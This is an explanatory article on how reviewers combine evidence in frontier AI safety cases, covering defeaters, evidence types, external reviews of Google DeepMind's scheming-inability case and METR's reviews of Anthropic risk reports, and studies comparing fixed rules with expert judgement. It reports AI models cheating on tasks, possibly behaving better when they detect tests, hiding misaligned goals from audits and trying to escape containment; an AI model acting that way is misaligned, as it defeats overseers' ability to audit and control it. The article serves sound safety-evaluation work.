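# Combining Evidence in AI Safety Case Reviews: Fixed Rules and Expert Judgement

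## What is a safety case, and what must its reviewer combine?

A safety case is a document that uses evidence and step-by-step reasoning to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft, and since about 2024 AI developers and governments have been adapting them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A reviewer, who may work for the developer, a regulator or an outside body, reads the case and decides whether its conclusion holds. The evidence may include test scores, attempted break-ins, audits, incident logs and specialists' opinions, which the reviewer must combine into one verdict. Researchers in other fields have compared expert judgement with simple rules fixed in advance for combining evidence, and the rules have often done at least as well. Whether this finding applies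 to AI safety cases is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what a safety case contains.

Safety cases grew out of industrial accidents, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (*Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. The most widely used definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence, whose online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case for an AI model must therefore specify how and where the model will be used, since a model that is safe for summarising office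 documents may not be safe with access to the internet.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Two months later, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced.

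AI developers have not copied the older practice exactly. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case in aviation or nuclear power begins with the design and continues until the system retires, whereas most AI safety cases begin once the model exists and somebody wants to deploy it. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of years of engineering decisions, not because its test flights ended without a crash. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer, which is that developers discover much of what a large model can do only after training it, so they cannot trace its behaviour back to a specification. Either way, reviewers today mostly get evidence about how a finished model behaves.

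### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The top-level claim is the conclusion that the whole case supports. It is supported by smaller claims, called sub-claims, which are supported by evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects each level to the next.

Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines, has this structure. Its top-level claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The first sub-claim is that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, roughly a grasp of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. The company supports the first sub-claim with literature and its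 own threat modelling, and the second with evaluations on proxy tasks. The top-level claim depends on both sub-claims. If a model could do severe harm without much stealth, test results showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks stealth would not support the conclusion.

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it stands, breaks or weakens a step of the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a developer claims that it can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support this, about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency protocol. The argument also needs a side-claim that staff carry out these activities one after another with no delay in between, and a reviewer may not think to doubt it if it isn't written down.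 The evidence for the emergency protocol is a successful test, and the defeater is that there are signs staff would not follow the protocol under pressure.

They distinguish three types of defeater, which the same shutdown test can illustrate. A rebutting defeater attacks a claim directly, as a record of a real shutdown that took two weeks would. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, as a discovery that the test log was unreliable would. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference from accepted evidence. For example, the test went well, but everyone knew the date in advance.

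### The kinds of evidence

For some severe risks, a reviewer could once rely on one kind of evidence. AISI wrote in 2024 that capability tests were enough for risks such as an irreversible loss of human control, because models of the time lacked the capabilities needed to cause it. It expected that more capable models would need other arguments. This shift is now visible at OpenAI, which relies on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring during training because it cannot yet fully trust the model's alignment.

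Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted evidence into seven families, from behavioural tests to mathematical proof. Their empirical family is very broad, and splitting it is useful for a frontier model because good results on capability evaluations, safeguard tests and alignment audits mean different things.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as what share of a set of hacking tasks it completes. The result is usually a percentage, and a low one supports the argument that the model is too weak to do harm. But the percentage depends on how hard the tasks are, so a model that solves 20% of a hard set may be more dangerous than one that solves 60% of an easy set. The percentage also doesn't show the score at which a model becomes capable of harm, so someone has to argue for where that threshold should be.

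Tests of safeguards measure how well refusals, filters, monitors and sandboxes withstand attack. Red teams, people whose job is to break the safeguards, do much of this work, and OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape its containment. Results are measured in breaks per attempt or hours of work before the first break. Developers hope for no breaks, but that result is hard to interpret. AISI calls it negative evidence and says that trusting it requires a further argument that the red team was capable and well motivated. Even no breaks in 300 independent attempts is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of about 1% per attempt, assuming real attackers behave like the testers. They may not, and Anthropic has warned, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that single-prompt tests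 and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use.

In an alignment audit, auditors look for goals or habits that the developer did not intend, such as cheating on a task or sabotaging it. They set up situations in which the model could gain by misbehaving, then read what it did. They may report how often the model misbehaved in these situations, or only that they found nothing. Either result depends on which situations the auditors thought of and on whether the model behaves the same way when it can detect a test. Auditors may also read the chain of thought, the working text a model produces before its answer. As OpenAI points out, a model can cheat without writing down that it intends to, so a chain of thought with no sign of cheating does not rule it out.

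Interpretability findings concern the network's internal activity. Researchers might report that a detector trained on that activity identifies deceptive answers with a certain accuracy, or that one internal feature drives refusals. Such results are evidence about the interpretability tool at least as much as about the model. In AISI's sketches of how interpretability could be used in a safety case, a red team or some other source of evidence has to establish the detector's accuracy.

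Incident and field data come from actual use and are naturally measured as incidents per number of hours or conversations. Their main advantage is that they record real events, but they include only those that somebody noticed, often in an earlier version of the system or in lower-risk use. The field has made little use of these data so far. Lee and colleagues found that no more than a tenth of the studies they examined linked claims to operational monitoring and governance actions.

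Process evidence shows whether the organisation assessed the risks, kept records and had someone accountable sign off. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes an approach to risk informed by ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An auditor reports conformity or a list of gaps, not a rate of harm. The reviewer can infer safety from conformity only with a strong extra premise, which Lee and colleagues spell out: no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risks.

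Experts give their opinions as ratings or probabilities. The reviewer ultimately wants a probability, but expressing all the evidence as probabilities doesn't remove the overlap between an expert's opinion and the evidence behind it. If an expert reads the red-team report and then says 90%, that figure already takes the report into account, and a reviewer who adds the two together counts the report twice.

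So a reviewer has no ready way to weigh a 20% solve rate against three months without an incident or a clean process audit. It would help to know how independent, recent and reproducible the evidence is, and how much of the intended use it covers, but Lee and colleagues found that many safety cases omit this information.

### Collecting, scoring and combining

Reviewers can easily conflate three tasks. Collecting means running the tests and gathering the documents. Scoring means judging how well each item supports its sub-claim. Combining means turning the scores into a verdict on the top-level claim. A reviewer who reads the whole file and forms an overall impression has scored and combined the evidence at once, so if the verdict is wrong, nobody can tell which of the two tasks was done badly.

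Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0, which separates confidence in a claim from the weight of the evidence for it. If a reviewer was 90% sure of a sub-claim before a test and is 92% sure after it, confidence is high, but the test added only two percentage points. A test that raised a reviewer's confidence from 40% to 80% provided much weightier evidence, although the final confidence is lower.

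The weight of an item of evidence also depends on what evidence the reviewer already has, so scoring items is not fully separate from combining them. By the rules of probability, the reviewer should multiply existing confidence in a claim by the probability of the new result if the claim is true, divided by the overall probability of that result. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that confidence that a safeguard holds is 0.60 after one red team has failed to break it. A second team with the same methods will probably fail too, with probability 0.97 if the safeguard is sound and 0.92 if it is not, so its failure raises confidence only to 0.61. For a team with quite different methods, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.15, and its failure would raise confidence to 0.90. The reports from these two second teams can therefore deserve very different scores, even if they look alike on paper.

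Rules and experts are compared here on how well they combine evidence. People still choose the tests and, for most of the evidence above, assign the scores. A fair comparison measures whether the expert or the rule gets closer to the truth when both use the same scored items.

Psychologists who compare fixed rules with expert judgement use the terms criterion, cue and cue validity, which can be illustrated by buying a used car. The buyer wants to know what the car will cost in repairs over the next year. That cost is the criterion, the outcome that the judgement tries to predict and can later be scored against. Cues are items of evidence, put on a scale, that help to predict the criterion, such as mileage, age and a mechanic's rating. Cue validity is how strongly a cue correlates with the criterion. To find it for mileage, one would record the mileage of several hundred cars and their repair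 bills a year later, then compute the correlation, which is 0 if mileage has no linear relation to the bill and 1 or −1 if the relation is perfectly linear. The same calculation for red-team results would need a long record of AI systems, each with its test results and its later history of harm. Severe harms matter most but are rare, so even a long record would contain few of them.

The buyer can combine the cues in several ways. With unaided expert judgement, a mechanic looks at everything and names a figure without following a set procedure. Structured expert judgement uses a set procedure, such as the Delphi method, in which several mechanics give separate estimates, see the group's answers and then revise their own.

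A linear rule takes the mechanics out of the combining altogether. It multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a cue and each w is its weight. The weights may come from past data or from an expert's opinion about what matters. An equal-weight rule instead puts all the cues on one scale, reverses some where needed so that a higher number always favours the same verdict, and gives each cue the same weight. Both rules are fixed because the same cues always produce the same verdict.

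A probability model of the argument accounts for how the claims depend on each other. For the car, it would describe how the engine, gearbox and brakes might fail, how likely each failure is, and whether one makes another more likely. For a safety case, it starts with probabilities for the lowest claims and uses them to calculate probabilities for the claims above. This can be done with a Bayesian network, a diagram that assigns each claim a probability conditional on the claims it depends on. Barrett and colleagues instead use simpler formulas from Assurance 2.0. They separate scoring from combining, and use a panel of language models in place of experts to score the lowest claims.

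Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom one thought well of quantified confidence and 13 did not. Some objected to scoring because they doubted that qualitative evidence can be reduced to a single number. Others did not trust the top-level results. Barrett and colleagues also cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who found that the inventors of methods for quantifying confidence usually illustrate them with examples and seldom test them by experiment or against historical cases.

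### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer wants to deploy an AI system for a stated use. A reviewer has read the evidence and given each of five sub-claims a probability of being true.

| Sub-claim | Reviewer's probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capability absent | 0.80 |
| Safeguards hold | 0.70 |
| Monitoring works | 0.60 |
| No harmful goals found | 0.75 |
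| Test setting matches deployment | 0.30 |

The reviewer has now collected and scored the evidence. Each figure is a degree of belief, so 0.70 means the reviewer is 70% confident that the safeguards hold, not that they stop 70% of attacks. The five figures share a scale, which real evidence rarely does, but the sub-claims play different parts in the argument. The reviewer is least confident that the test setting matches deployment, and the evidence for the other four sub-claims comes largely from tests.

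## How do reviewers of AI safety cases reach a verdict today?

The reviewer in the invented example still has to turn five probabilities into a decision. In the few published reviews of real AI safety arguments, reviewers split the argument into claims, rate the claims in words rather than probabilities, and then reach an overall verdict by judgement. None of the reviews described below gives a formula or table for turning the ratings into a verdict.

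### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) gives the fullest account of how such a review works. Six reviewers each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified the safety case's top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. In between, the reviewers had little contact with the company and worked mainly from what it had published.

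The reviewers began with some background reading, since safety cases were new to several of them. Each then read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that the first opinions voiced would not shape everyone else's. Next, they examined the scope of the case together. They could not establish whether the company had used the case to decide on a deployment or had written it as research, and they found no definition of the "severe harm" that the model supposedly could not cause. Drawing on New York's RAISE Act and British security guidance, they defined it as a single incident with more than $1 billion of damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also identified four ways a model inside Google might cause such harm, and concluded that the stakes were high enough to require very strict standards of evidence.

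Two reviewers searched for defeaters. Each questioned every step in one branch of the argument, then criticised the other reviewer's work. They listed 20 defeaters, half of which Google DeepMind had already raised. One new defeater concerns the argument's structure, which treats a lack of either stealth or situational awareness as enough for safety. The reviewers objected that a model with little situational awareness could still do harm if its instructions happened to supply the facts it lacked.

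The reviewers also disputed the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind had used this premise to argue that a model would need exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it deployed faulty code. Neither accident involved stealth. CrowdStrike is the better counter-example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold.

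The reviewers then weighed the evidence for each claim by asking whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. A likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a number. The reviewers instead rated the weight of the evidence, not their confidence in the claim, on a five-category scale: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

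| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The evidence therefore gave moderate support to narrow claims about these particular tests and only weak support to the claims needed for a deployment decision. In the stealth column, two moderate ratings are followed by a weak one. This is reasonable if the conclusion depends on both of the earlier claims. For example, if two independent claims are each 70% likely to be true, there is only a 49% chance that both are. But the reviewers argued for the weak rating separately, because the tests were narrow, a model might fail them for other reasons, and tools and other software around a deployed model could make it more capable than it was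 in the tests.

The number of tests also overstated the amount of evidence. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests were variations on one pattern, and the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they thought only two gave the company's claim meaningful support. They described two of the others as barely informative in one appendix and as weak evidence against the claim in another. To assign each of those two a likelihood ratio, they would have had to choose between a value slightly above 1 and one slightly below 1.

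The reviewers gave three reasons for not publishing such numbers: the likelihoods would be highly subjective, the items of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results carried over to deployment. The last reason is the most persuasive, because those disputes are about how to score the evidence, and no method of combining scores could settle them. Overlap is no less of a problem for a person who combines the evidence mentally than for simple arithmetic.

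The two reviewers who did the weighing thought it worthwhile because it made them look at the evidence from different angles. But they reported that "the outputs were not directly useful" and recommended the exercise only if time permits. The outputs could hardly have changed the verdict by then, because under the reviewers' method a case with unanswered defeaters is incomplete, and estimating confidence in the top-level claim makes sense only once the logic is sound. Many defeaters remained, so the reviewers gave no overall confidence estimate and concluded that the case had important gaps.

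This amounts to a gate, a condition that must be met regardless of the other evidence. The reviewers applied the same logic in their counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the parts the case depends on most. One counter-case contains six separate objections to the company's use of test results, any of which would defeat the claim if it were strong enough. So the review did have a kind of procedure for combining evidence, although people still had to judge whether each objection was strong enough.

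It is hard to tell how much this structure improved the verdict. According to an appendix, many of the later findings were already among the doubts reviewers had when they first read the case alone, at least once the team combined its notes, and more experienced members spotted more of them. The structured analysis left out a few good points from that first reading, such as the objection that the case covers only a model's ability to scheme and not its inclination to. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias in its own favour. That is a sensible way to find flaws, but it makes a negative verdict more likely under any method.

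### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has worked much more closely with the developer it reviews. Its first review was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and it published two more in the first half of 2026. Risk reports closely resemble safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), for example, argues claim by claim that its models pose little risk of catastrophe.

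For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers saw the full report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, as well as a draft of the company's internal review. They shared a chat channel with Anthropic's staff and asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. Some answers led them to drop or downgrade an objection. METR says that the five withheld passages had no large influence on its conclusions, but without the private answers, an outsider cannot retrace every step.

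METR rated the main claims on whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR itself agreed with the claim based on evidence from any source. It found no serious problem with the clarity of the explanation for any claim it rated. The totals for reasoning and agreement across all 15 claims are as follows.

| METR's view of the reasoning | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain |
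|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Significant issue | 2 | 5 | 1 |

METR agreed with every conclusion whose reasoning it thought sufficient, and usually agreed less when it found a significant issue. One of the two exceptions is the top-level conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe enabled by the model's misaligned actions is "very low but not negligible", which METR agreed with despite significant issues with the reasoning. It did so partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of capability, and said it would otherwise have been less confident.

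METR had two major objections. First, it argued that the alignment audit might not be sensitive enough, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the audit had missed. For example, when it measured the length of tasks the models could handle, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which the previous model did, though its methods for finding cheating were not identical for the two. Second, METR objected that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

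These objections left METR "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four general claims, that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the audit. If METR had let the weakest claim set the verdict, it would have been uncertain overall. It may have been right not to, because Anthropic offers the claims as considerations that each count against sabotage, and doubt about one need not undermine the others. But METR does not say how much a doubtful claim should lower its agreement with the conclusion, so another reviewer with the same ratings could reach a different verdict.

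METR's labels can't fill this gap because METR defines them by how an issue affects the report's key conclusion. A "significant" issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn that conclusion, while a "critical" issue is severe enough to make METR disagree with it. The reviewer must therefore know how an issue affects the verdict before choosing its label. The labels are useful for telling Anthropic and the public how much each problem matters, but they can't be used to work out the verdict from the individual issues.

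METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows this more clearly. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, in AI or any other field. It relied mainly on the same survey, in which METR found several problems. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. Five of the 16 participants at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But METR (2026) noted in its summary of the original review that this count treated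 one missing answer as a no.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. METR said that without that evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have called some of the issues "critical". The same flaws in the survey would have mattered more because METR would have had less evidence to rely on.

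METR let evidence from outside the report make up for weak reasoning inside it, while the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case let nothing make up for an unanswered defeater. To some extent they were answering different questions. The DeepMind reviewers asked whether the company's argument justified its conclusion. METR asked that too, and often answered no, but it then asked whether the conclusion was true. Later events can confirm or refute a verdict on whether a model is dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the argument was good, since a model can turn out to be harmless even though its developer argued badly. A study that scores reviewers against outcomes would therefore have to use verdicts on whether the conclusion was true.

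### How developers word their own verdicts

Anthropic also expresses its overall judgements in words. In June 2026 it published a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic (2026) first rated the alignment risk "low" in the card's summary, then corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match a later section. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anyone who had read only the uncorrected summary and the August rating would have missed the increase, because both ratings were "low".

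A correction like this is trivial, but it points to a weakness of ratings given in words. Unless the boundary between "very low" and "low" is defined, a reader can't check which rating the evidence supports or tell how much worse things had to get before the rating changed.

The August risk report contains something like a formula for the expected harm from misalignment that no one engineered, along eight named routes to catastrophe. Anthropic treats this harm as a sum over several types of misalignment, some already known and others that would be severe but have so far gone unnoticed. The harm from each type is the product of three factors, which are roughly how likely such misalignment is, how much harm it would lead to, and how likely the company's safeguards are to miss it. Anthropic then argues for ratings such as "high", "low" or "very low" for most of the factors.

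This lays out an argument clearly and lets a critic see which factor to attack. To work as a fixed rule, however, it would need a number for each word or a table that gives the product of any two words. The choice of numbers makes a large difference. Suppose that a risk has one "high" factor and two "low" ones, and that "high" means 0.9. "Low" could ordinarily mean either 0.1 or 0.01. The product is 0.009 in the first case and 0.00009 in the second, which is a hundred times smaller.

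The factors also share the assumption that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be able to evade its oversight in secret. Anthropic argues that this is the case, and so treats the lack of observed severe misalignment as evidence that there is little of it. If the models are better at hiding than the company thinks, several ratings are too low at once.

In the earlier report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the total risk was low because each of the eight routes contributed little, and METR agreed with this step. Whether the step holds depends on how little each route contributes. As an invented example, if the routes are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of leading to catastrophe, the total is about 0.8%. If each has a 2% chance, the total is about 15%, which few people would call low.

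OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would require a verdict much earlier, before a developer continued a frontier training run. Reviewers would then lack the record of uneventful public use that helped to persuade METR in both of its 2026 reviews. They would have to rely more on tests and on the developer's reasoning, the parts that METR and the DeepMind reviewers found weakest. A three-month review, like that of Google DeepMind's case, would also delay the run or finish too late to affect it.

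### Access, independence and the right to disagree in public

METR gave Anthropic a general right to veto publication of both of METR's 2026 reviews, but hoped to end this arrangement after the pilot phase. METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had failed to appear. Anthropic's checks led METR to reword one minor issue in the March review and removed nothing from the later one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies' redactions had hidden nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps readers judge a verdict that depends partly on secret evidence.

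By October 2026 Anthropic had agreed to better terms for METR, an outside evaluator. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Outsiders with this kind of access are called embedded evaluators. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can still demand narrow redactions, but it can no longer veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

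Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. It is in the lowest tier, where evaluators study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not done so when the blogger thezvi (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

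Reviewers with an employee's access can read transcripts and talk to staff, so they can check for themselves whether, for instance, a survey put pressure on its respondents. In its review of the survey, METR had to rely on Anthropic's summaries of the follow-up conversations. But closer access could make reviewers more lenient, since they get to know the people whose work they judge and may want to be invited back.

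Money is a more obvious threat to independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should do this job while having other significant business with the developer. Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

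All of this embedded evaluation is voluntary. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed an accord at the White House in late September that commits them to independent external auditors, but the developers still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they publish. If a developer holds back reviews that disagree with it, the published ones will make reviewers look more favourable and more unanimous than they were. Anyone who later checks reviewers' verdicts against what happened would then have a biased sample.

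## Do fixed rules predict better than experts in other fields?

Nobody appears to have checked AI safety reviewers' verdicts against what later happened. Psychologists have checked the predictions of clinicians, parole officials and admissions staff in this way for almost a century, and in most of their comparisons a fixed rule predicted at least as well as the experts. The main exception is medical diagnosis, where doctors have often predicted at least as well as the rule.

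### Meehl's question

The American psychologist Paul Meehl framed the debate in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He considered practical decisions that require a forecast with only a few possible outcomes, such as whether to release a prisoner on parole or admit an applicant to law school. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) restates Meehl's question as whether a statistical rule or a clinician makes more accurate forecasts when both have the same fixed set of data about each person. Meehl answered that the rule would never do worse.

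The question concerns only how to combine the data, so a rule could use an interviewer's impressions if somebody recorded them in a form the rule could process. Meehl thought that open-ended questions still needed a clinician. His statistical rules were also a special kind of fixed rule, because they relied on how often each outcome had occurred in past cases. A tax office that grants a credit to everyone below an income limit follows a fixed rule too, but it isn't forecasting anything. A gate in a safety review is often closer to the income limit than to Meehl's rules, and the evidence in this section has little bearing on rules that don't forecast.

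The earliest comparison Meehl found came from Illinois, where the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the parole board in the 1920s. Burgess assembled 21 factors, including a man's age, type of offence, whether he had offended before and whether he had ever held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the points. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

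In a 1928 report, Burgess compared his rule with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men who had come before the board. The rule predicted success for anyone with at least ten points. The table gives the percentage of each forecaster's predictions that were correct, as Recht reports it.

| Forecaster | Predictions of success | Predictions of a parole violation |
|---|---|---|
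| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's rule | 86% | 51% |

The rule's lead over the psychiatrists was small. It beat the first by one percentage point on successes and only equalled the second on violations, although neither psychiatrist matched it on both. The rule probably had the harder task, because it had to classify everyone while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". But a rule looks better than it is if its author tests it on the same records he used to choose its factors. The rule was also imprecise, since about half of the men it marked as likely violators did not violate their parole.

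Burgess had used an equal-weight rule, in which a history of employment counted as much as the type of offence. It is surprising that such a crude sum could compete with two psychiatrists, and this needs a separate explanation. Meehl found about 20 comparisons of rules with clinicians for his book, depending on how one classifies the borderline ones, and the rule did at least as well in nearly all of them.

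### The size of the advantage

Two large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, later tested Meehl's conclusion. One of them, *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covered 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate than the experts.

Grove and colleagues also counted wins, because an average can hide variation. They put the results on a common scale and treated a lead as substantial only if it passed a set cut-off. Across all 136 studies, the rule had a substantial lead in 46%, the expert had one in just under 6%, and the remaining 48% were close to ties. Summaries of the paper quote different percentages, partly because it contains several analyses, in which the rules won substantially in 33% to 47% of studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. In the 1996 preface to his book,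 excerpted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl puts the experts' share at "not more than 5 percent", slightly below that range. Even with the lowest figure for the rules and the highest for the experts, the rules had a substantial lead about twice as often.

The rules' advantage held for different prediction tasks and types of expert, and it held for more experienced experts too. Experts did worse relative to the rules when the evidence included a clinical interview, which may be surprising, since an interview lets an expert notice things that a form leaves out.

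The second meta-analysis, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006), focused on mental health practitioners. It drew 92 effect sizes (standardised measures of the difference between two methods) from 67 studies, found in a search of 56 years of research. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall. In the most stringent sample of studies, which supplied 48 of the effect sizes, their accuracy was 13% higher. Recht reports that 52% of these 48 favoured the statistical method, 38% showed comparable performance and 10% favoured the clinicians. The size of the advantage depended on what the practitioners were predicting, where the data were gathered, the type of formula, and how much information the practitioners and the formula had. Ægisdóttir and colleagues therefore recommended formulas for some conditions and clinical methods for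 others.

Both teams searched much of the same literature, so their results are not independent. Studies of hiring and university admissions give better evidence that the finding holds in other fields. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared formulas with the overall judgements of experts, including experts who knew the jobs and organisations in question. The formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with job performance, against 0.28 for the experts' predictions. For students' grades, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.48.

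The first of these gaps is often described as an improvement of more than 50%, which is correct but makes it sound larger than it is. Suppose an employer picks two applicants at random and bets that the one with the higher prediction will do the job better. If predictions and performance follow the usual bell curves, the employer wins about 59% of these bets with the experts' predictions and about 65% with the formula's. That improvement is well worth having for a company that hires hundreds of people, but a 65% chance of winning wouldn't justify much confidence in any single bet.

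Rules and experts did about equally well in roughly half of the studies Grove and colleagues reviewed. When they tie, a clinic that sees thousands of patients would usually have reason to prefer the rule, because it is cheaper and always gives the same answer for the same data. The saving matters less in AI safety, where a developer might need only a handful of major reviews a year and the harm from a wrong verdict could far outweigh the cost of the reviewers' time.

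### Why doctors often hold their own

The results differ for medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies of 13 conditions, such as blood clots, fractures and throat infections, with 46 comparisons between doctors and a diagnostic rule on the same patients. The review used two measures rather than a single accuracy figure: how many patients each method judged free of the disease, and what share of those patients had it, meaning their diagnosis was missed.

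No rule did better than doctors on both missed diagnoses and false alarms in any of the 46 comparisons. Rules and doctors missed similar shares of diagnoses in 36 of them. Rules missed more in eight and fewer in two, but in those two they also raised more false alarms.

In five of the 46 comparisons, the doctors had access to the rule's result, so only the other 41 bear on Meehl's question. The review's figures imply that the rule did better on one measure and no worse on the other in seven of these, while the doctors did better on one or both measures and worse on neither in 14. The rule and the doctors tied on both measures in another 16, and each did better on one measure in the remaining four. These results are very different from the pattern that Grove and colleagues found.

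Sanders and colleagues attribute much of the difference between rules and doctors to thresholds. Someone must choose how high a diagnostic score has to be before a patient counts as possibly ill. One study they reviewed shows how much this choice matters. It applied the Wells score, a points system for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), to 607 emergency patients, of whom 61 had an embolism.

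| Method | Patients cleared | Cleared patients who had an embolism |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 73% | 6.3% |
| Wells score, clearing patients below 2 points | 54% | 4.0% |
| Wells score, clearing patients with 4 points or fewer | 74% | 5.5% |

With the higher cut-off, the score performs almost the same as the doctors. With the lower one, it misses about 13 embolisms while the doctors miss about 28, but it flags over a hundred more patients for further tests. Which cut-off is better depends on how bad a missed embolism is compared with an unnecessary scan.

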